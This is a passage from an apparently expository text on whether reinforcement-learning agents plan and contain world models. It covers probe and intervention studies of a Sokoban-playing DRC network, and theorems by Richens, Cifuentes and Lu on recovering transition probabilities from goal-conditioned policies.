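The routes also appeared in levels unlike those used in training, including levels with extra boxes, with walls that appeared or vanished during play, or with no agent at all. A memorised response to familiar boards is unlikely to explain these cases.

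### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed too. Each value k of a concept has a weight vector w_k in the trained probe. They added this vector to the memory g at the square they wanted to change:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and without intervention the agent took the short one. The researchers then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels, the routes were paths for the agent to walk, and in another set of 200 they were paths for pushing a box. As a control, they added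 random vectors of about the same length. The table gives the percentage of successful interventions in each of the network's three layers.

| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path | From the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

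The random vectors sometimes worked, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route is enough to make the agent leave it, but their results varied widely from one vector to the next. The vectors from the probe did far better, and they were better in all three layers. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, editing only some of the squares changed the decoded arrows along the whole route. That supports the view that the agent acts on a plan and that the edited squares feed into it.

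### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the computation that produces these routes. They studied another DRC(3,3) network, trained for two billion steps. Its hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. They inspected every channel by hand and found they could read the plan from individual channels without a probe.

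They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*. For example, one channel is strongly active on the squares from which a box will move right. Twenty channels describe box movements, ten describe the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. Some are short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as one box moving down through it now and another moving right through it later. Once the first box has moved, the second plan moves into the short-term channel.

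To check these labels, the researchers deleted what a group of channels carried from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

The convolution weights between these channels extend the routes. Leaving out the LSTM's gates, the update of the "right" channel at row i and column j has roughly this form:

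$$h_{\rightarrow}(i,j) \;\leftarrow\; a\,h_{\rightarrow}(i,j-1) + b\,h_{\rightarrow}(i,j+1) + c\,h_{\downarrow}(i-1,j) - d\sum_{k \neq \rightarrow} h_{k}(i,j) + e(i,j)$$

where a, b, c and d are positive weights. The term with a extends a route forward, because a box that moves right from the previous square arrives here and can move right again. The term with b extends a route backward from its end. The term with c is a turn: a box that moves down from the square above arrives here and can then go right. The turn weights are smaller than the straight ones, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. The term with d makes the directions compete at each square. The last term, e, comes from the picture of the board, and is positive next to boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

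Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row, with nothing between them. The picture activates the "right" channel at column 2 and at column 5, the last square before the target. One update fills in columns 3 and 4, completing the route. Extending the route from the box alone would take three updates.

If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back through the same weights and erases the route. The network can then try another direction from an earlier square, which is a form of backtracking. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 512 levels by making the negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, partly because negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses.

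When two equally good routes lead from a box to a target, the one with slightly stronger activation suppresses the other within a few ticks. After the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The finished box route passes into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole grid, and the final layers use it to choose the action.

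### What probes and interventions each establish

Taufeeque and colleagues compared their channels with the earlier probes by using each to change the agent's next move. The table shows how often each succeeded on 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next move, spread over the grid | 99.7 |
| Channels that hold only the next move, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
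| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7 |

Editing the channels worked better than using the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe learns whatever helps it predict, whether or not the network uses it. (The agent-movement scores are low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.)

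The channels with the highest scores in the table represent only the agent's next move, not a plan. An intervention that changes the next action therefore shows that an activation influences behaviour, but not that it is part of a plan. Bush and colleagues tested for more, because the agent had to follow a different route to the end of the level.

Intervening by adding a vector can produce activations that never occur in normal play, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it usually works. Examining the weights provides a separate check, because the network applies the same convolutions to every board.

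### Whether a learned search is just a set of heuristics

A model-free algorithm trained the DRC network to play Sokoban, yet the network stores moves well before it makes them, improves them when it has more time, and acts differently when researchers edit the stored moves. Its weights also encode where a box ends up after a push, which is a component of a transition model. This is evidence against the objection that the network has learned many rules of thumb and that calling the result planning is generous, if those rules are taken to link patterns on the board directly to moves.

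The objection is more convincing if it concerns the search itself. In Sokoban each step slightly reduces the reward, so a planner that compared routes by their expected reward would take their lengths into account. The DRC network prefers short routes because each update extends a route by one square, so short routes usually connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

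Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen route for reasons unrelated to which route is better. The researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning.

The size of the training boards also limits the search. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, where activations don't have to travel far. On larger boards they fade before the two ends of a route meet, and on one family of zig-zag levels the network failed on every board larger than 15 × 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved these levels up to 25 × 25. We would expect this improvement from a procedure that extends routes step by step, but not from a collection of memorised board patterns. But larger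 multipliers could leave the activations stuck in a loop or changing at random.

Whether the network plans depends partly on how planning is defined. It meets the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, but not a stricter definition that requires the agent to compare the expected rewards of several complete plans.

### Other networks and other games

The grid-shaped memory makes this kind of search easy to learn. Each square of the board has its own place in the memory, and one convolution moves information about as far as one push moves a box. Each tick applies the same weights again. Guez and colleagues chose standard components with only a weak bias towards planning, but the version with a flat memory solved far fewer levels and didn't benefit from extra time.

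The result seems stable within the DRC design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found path channels and route-extending weights in all of them, and the competition between directions in most. They did not examine other architectures or games, and they note that a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn something different.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, which has no recurrent memory, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They write that it is still unknown whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

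## What a capable policy reveals about its environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can calculate the environment's transition function, to within a known error, from the actions the agent chooses, without seeing its activations. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture. By contrast, researchers who found routes inside Sokoban networks needed probes or a close reading of the weights, and each finding applied only to the networks they had studied.

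Planning uses a model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to infer the goal. The calculation by Richens and colleagues covers the remaining case, using a policy and its goals to infer the model. They present the result as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

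### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns *goal-conditioned policies*, which take a goal and the history so far and return an action. Unlike the Q-learning agent in the five-state environment, which had one fixed reward, a goal-conditioned agent can receive a new goal each time.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, on the next step, or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal may also include alternatives, in which case its depth is that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

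An agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1−δ times the highest achievable probability. If the best policy for the robot succeeds 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Under these conditions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

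$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this bound for a transition with a probability of 0.5, where it is loosest.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An observer can estimate the transition probability P to within 0.10 even from an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, provided the agent does so on every goal of depth 501. When P is 0 or 1, as in the original five-state environment, the error bound is zero and the observer recovers P exactly.

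The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, goals of depth 51 and no failures, the estimate can be off by 0.02, twice the probability. Limiting the error to a tenth of the probability would take goals of depth 19,801. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or some failures need not have learned about unlikely transitions.

### Reading a probability from a choice

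The proof describes a way to question the agent. Suppose that in the five-state environment X and Y send the agent back to S instead of ending the episode, and that going left from S leads to L on 70% of tries and to R on the rest. An observer who doesn't know the 70% gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- open by going left, and then land in L on at most k of ten tries at going left from S;
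- open by going right, and then land in L on more than k of ten tries at going left from S.

The first move commits the agent to one alternative. Either way, it must then return to S and go left until the ten tries are over. The agent can't affect how often it lands in L, so it should commit to the more likely outcome. The number of landings follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

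| k | Chance of at most k landings | Chance of more than k landings | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The observer raises k from 0 and notes where the agent switches. An optimal agent first goes left at k = 7, so with 10 tries the observer estimates P as 0.7. In general, the agent switches at the median of the distribution, which is always within one of P times the number of tries.

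An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. In this example, that condition holds at k = 6 and k = 7, so the agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. At k = 5 it has to go right, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85.

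Each try uses two sub-goals, one for going left from S and one for the outcome. The opening move adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The observer reads only the opening move and repeats the questions for every combination of state, action and next state. The proof therefore requires the agent to be competent only at these either-or goals, not at every goal of depth n. Each transition needs about as many of these goals as there are tries.

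This method would be slow for a large environment. With 25 tries, an observer who searches for each switch by halving the range needs about five questions per probability, or about 50 million for an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

At a depth of 1, the bound is useless, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about *myopic* agents, which are optimal only for goals that the next state must satisfy. They proved that, given such an agent's policy, each transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

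The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. All actions are then equally good, so any myopic policy is optimal, whatever the probability of reaching a given state. Someone who sees only the policy therefore can't rule out this environment.

If a myopic agent goes left when asked to reach L, the observer learns that going left is at least as likely to lead to L as going right. But the observer doesn't learn how likely either is, since both could be nearly certain to reach L or nearly certain to miss it. With a longer goal, the observer can make the agent compare the chance that an action leads to an outcome with the chance that it doesn't. A depth-3 goal, with an opening move and a single try, is enough to reveal whether P is above or below one half in an optimal agent's environment.

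### An experiment on agents that had models

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience from random actions, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

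| Maximum goal depth in the questions | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovery still worked, and its accuracy depended on the average failure rate. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, where n is the length of the longest goals an agent could pursue with an average failure rate of 4%.

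Each of these model-based agents estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with the estimate, but the recovery procedure used only the resulting policy. Planning with an estimated model probably explains why the method tolerated such bad failures. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, even if it is inaccurate. The use of an estimate also explains why deeper goals soon stopped helping. After 10,000 steps, an agent whose visits are evenly spread has tried each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and a frequency estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03 when the true probability is 0.2.

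The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can read out a model that an agent has and uses. It did not include an agent trained with a model-free algorithm, which is the case people would most like to know about.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. An agent that chooses at random can hedge. If it tosses a coin for its opening move, it achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, and its behaviour carries no information about the environment. The theorem for such agents therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The observer looks for the value of k at which the more probable opening move changes, and for n tries the error is at most

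$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With a transition probability of 0.5, 25 tries and no failures, this gives about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes considers the loss natural and compares it with testing whether a number is prime, where a quick randomised test needs less number theory than the efficient deterministic one.

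He also proves that the same bound holds when the agent doesn't see the true state, even if every state looks identical. This is possible because the questions require very little navigation. The agent needs knowledge only for its opening move. After that, it can wander at random, because it will eventually go left from S often enough by chance, and it may complete the goal without ever finding out that it has.

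The result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since wandering would no longer be optimal. The theorem also assumes an agent that already makes good choices. An agent whose observations never distinguish states could not learn those choices from experience.

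### Fewer and simpler goals

"At most 12 of 25 tries" covers nearly 17 million sequences of successes and failures, each an alternative way of achieving the goal. Cifuentes shows that goals with two alternatives are enough. The observer asks the agent to choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If the probability of success, P, is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

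For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n. The proof assumes a failure rate below 0.5, although Cifuentes thinks a longer proof could avoid this assumption. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment, but with a weaker guarantee.

The simpler goals make the result harder to apply to trained agents. In the original questions, the better alternative always has a probability of at least one half, whereas a run of 20 successes, each with a probability of 0.5, happens about once in a million attempts. The theorem requires the agent to choose well between two alternatives of this kind, but an agent that learned by trial and error would almost never receive a reward for either.

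### Agents that are good at only some goals

Richens and colleagues write that for any failure rate below 1, an observer can recover an arbitrarily accurate model if n is large enough. This assumes that the failure rate stays fixed as the goals get longer. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that it usually can't. If an agent is not optimal and chooses actions based only on the goal and the current state, then for every failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which its failure rate is higher. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible success rate on each stage of a repeated task has about 5% of the best possible rate of completing 300 stages.

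The original theorem remains true for each fixed depth, and Lu and colleagues don't dispute it. Their objection is that one weak spot can ruin a worst-case guarantee, even if the agent never needs that part of the environment. They therefore ask about one transition at a time and use goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. An observer asks the agent to choose between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r+1. In the example with a probability of 0.7 and ten tries, an optimal agent prefers seven landings in L to six, and seven to eight. This places the probability between 7/11 and 8/11, or 0.64 and 0.73. In general, for failure rates below 0.5, the error is at most

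$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The first term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the second doesn't shrink. With 1,000 tries, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the new bound is 0.032 and the one from Richens and colleagues is 0.017. The new bound is better when failures are rare and the number of tries is moderate.

To check a transition, the procedure needs its true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data, and tests whether the agent's choices are consistent with that number. It therefore can't be used to discover unknown dynamics, but it can show which parts of a known environment an agent has learned. Lu and colleagues tried it on an agent in a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, but often got stuck in loops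 when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with a model estimated from random experience.

Another of their theorems shows why the check needs outside information. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would succeed. An observer who sees only the policy and assumes that the agent is competent could therefore recover the wrong environment. The observer can't calculate the failure rate from the policy alone either, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy, which can't be calculated without knowing the dynamics.

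### "No model-free path to general agents"

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn a world model to generalise to long-horizon tasks. They add that this removes a key motivation for model-free approaches and supports architectures with explicit models.

The first claim follows from the theorem if "world model" means, as in the paper's definition, an approximation of the transition function that an observer can recover from the policy. The theorem takes only the finished policy as input, so it would apply equally to a policy trained by proximal policy optimisation and to one that came from planning with a perfect simulator. If a model-free algorithm produced an agent that met the conditions, the theorem would imply that the agent's policy encodes the dynamics, but not that the algorithm had estimated or consulted a model.

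The paper accepts that model-free agents may learn implicit world models and even plan, and cites the Sokoban work of Bush and colleagues among the evidence. "No model-free path" is therefore a claim about what a successful agent must have learned. The theorem does undermine one reason for choosing a model-free algorithm, the hope of avoiding the difficulty of learning the dynamics. It does not affect other reasons, such as not having to build a separate predictive component or limit its errors.

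The title changed in a similar way. The conference proceedings list the same work as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*. The other title's "contain" is closer to what the proof establishes, since "need" suggests that the agent uses the model to act.

The theorem also gives no information about policies for a single task. In the original five-state environment, the best policy is one decision, to go left at S, which reveals at most one bit. In a post on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment, researchers at Dovetail Research worked out the general amount. They assume that an observer starts by treating all possible environments as equally likely, then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for one reward function over states. Unless the reward is the same in every state, the observer gains log₂ A bits per state, where A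 is the number of actions, because in almost every environment exactly one action is best in each state.

With 20 states and 5 actions, a single-task policy contains about 46 bits. The transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals very little about each of them. The post concludes that agents can achieve many goals without full information about the world, and that good performance at such goals can't show that an agent has a full model. This applies to most agents that researchers train with model-free algorithms on a single game or control task.

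### Information the agent has and information it uses

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". In the example with ten tries, an agent could encode a model without using it. It could answer the questions from a table with one entry for each k from 0 to 10, where entries 0 to 6 are "right" and entries 7 to 10 are "left". An observer who reads the whole table can recover the probability of 0.7, but the agent reads one entry at a time and never computes a probability.

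The same gap appeared with the successor representation, from which a person could calculate transition probabilities that the agent itself never worked out.

The theorem's full condition, however, requires competence at too many goals for an agent to store every answer in a table. By Cifuentes's count, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has on the order of 2^10,200 goals of depth 51, even if each has only two alternatives. An agent competent at all of them must work out its answers from something much smaller, and a compact description of the dynamics is an obvious candidate. But this argument goes beyond the theorem, whose proof uses only a small set of goals, few enough for a network to memorise in a small environment. Even if the agent does use such a description, the theorem does not show which computation it performs, or whether it predicts and compares the results of its actions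 at run time.

An agent can also use a model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose a myopic agent stores the complete transition function and, for every request, looks up how likely each action is to succeed and picks the best. It uses its model on every move to predict and compare consequences one step ahead, but nobody could recover any of the probabilities from its choices. Similarly, an agent with an accurate model and a poor planner may fail the competence condition. The questions then aren't guaranteed to recover what it knows, though a probe on its activations might recover it. Lu and colleagues draw no conclusion about transitions that fail their check, because bad performance could come from a wrong model or from bad planning with a right one.
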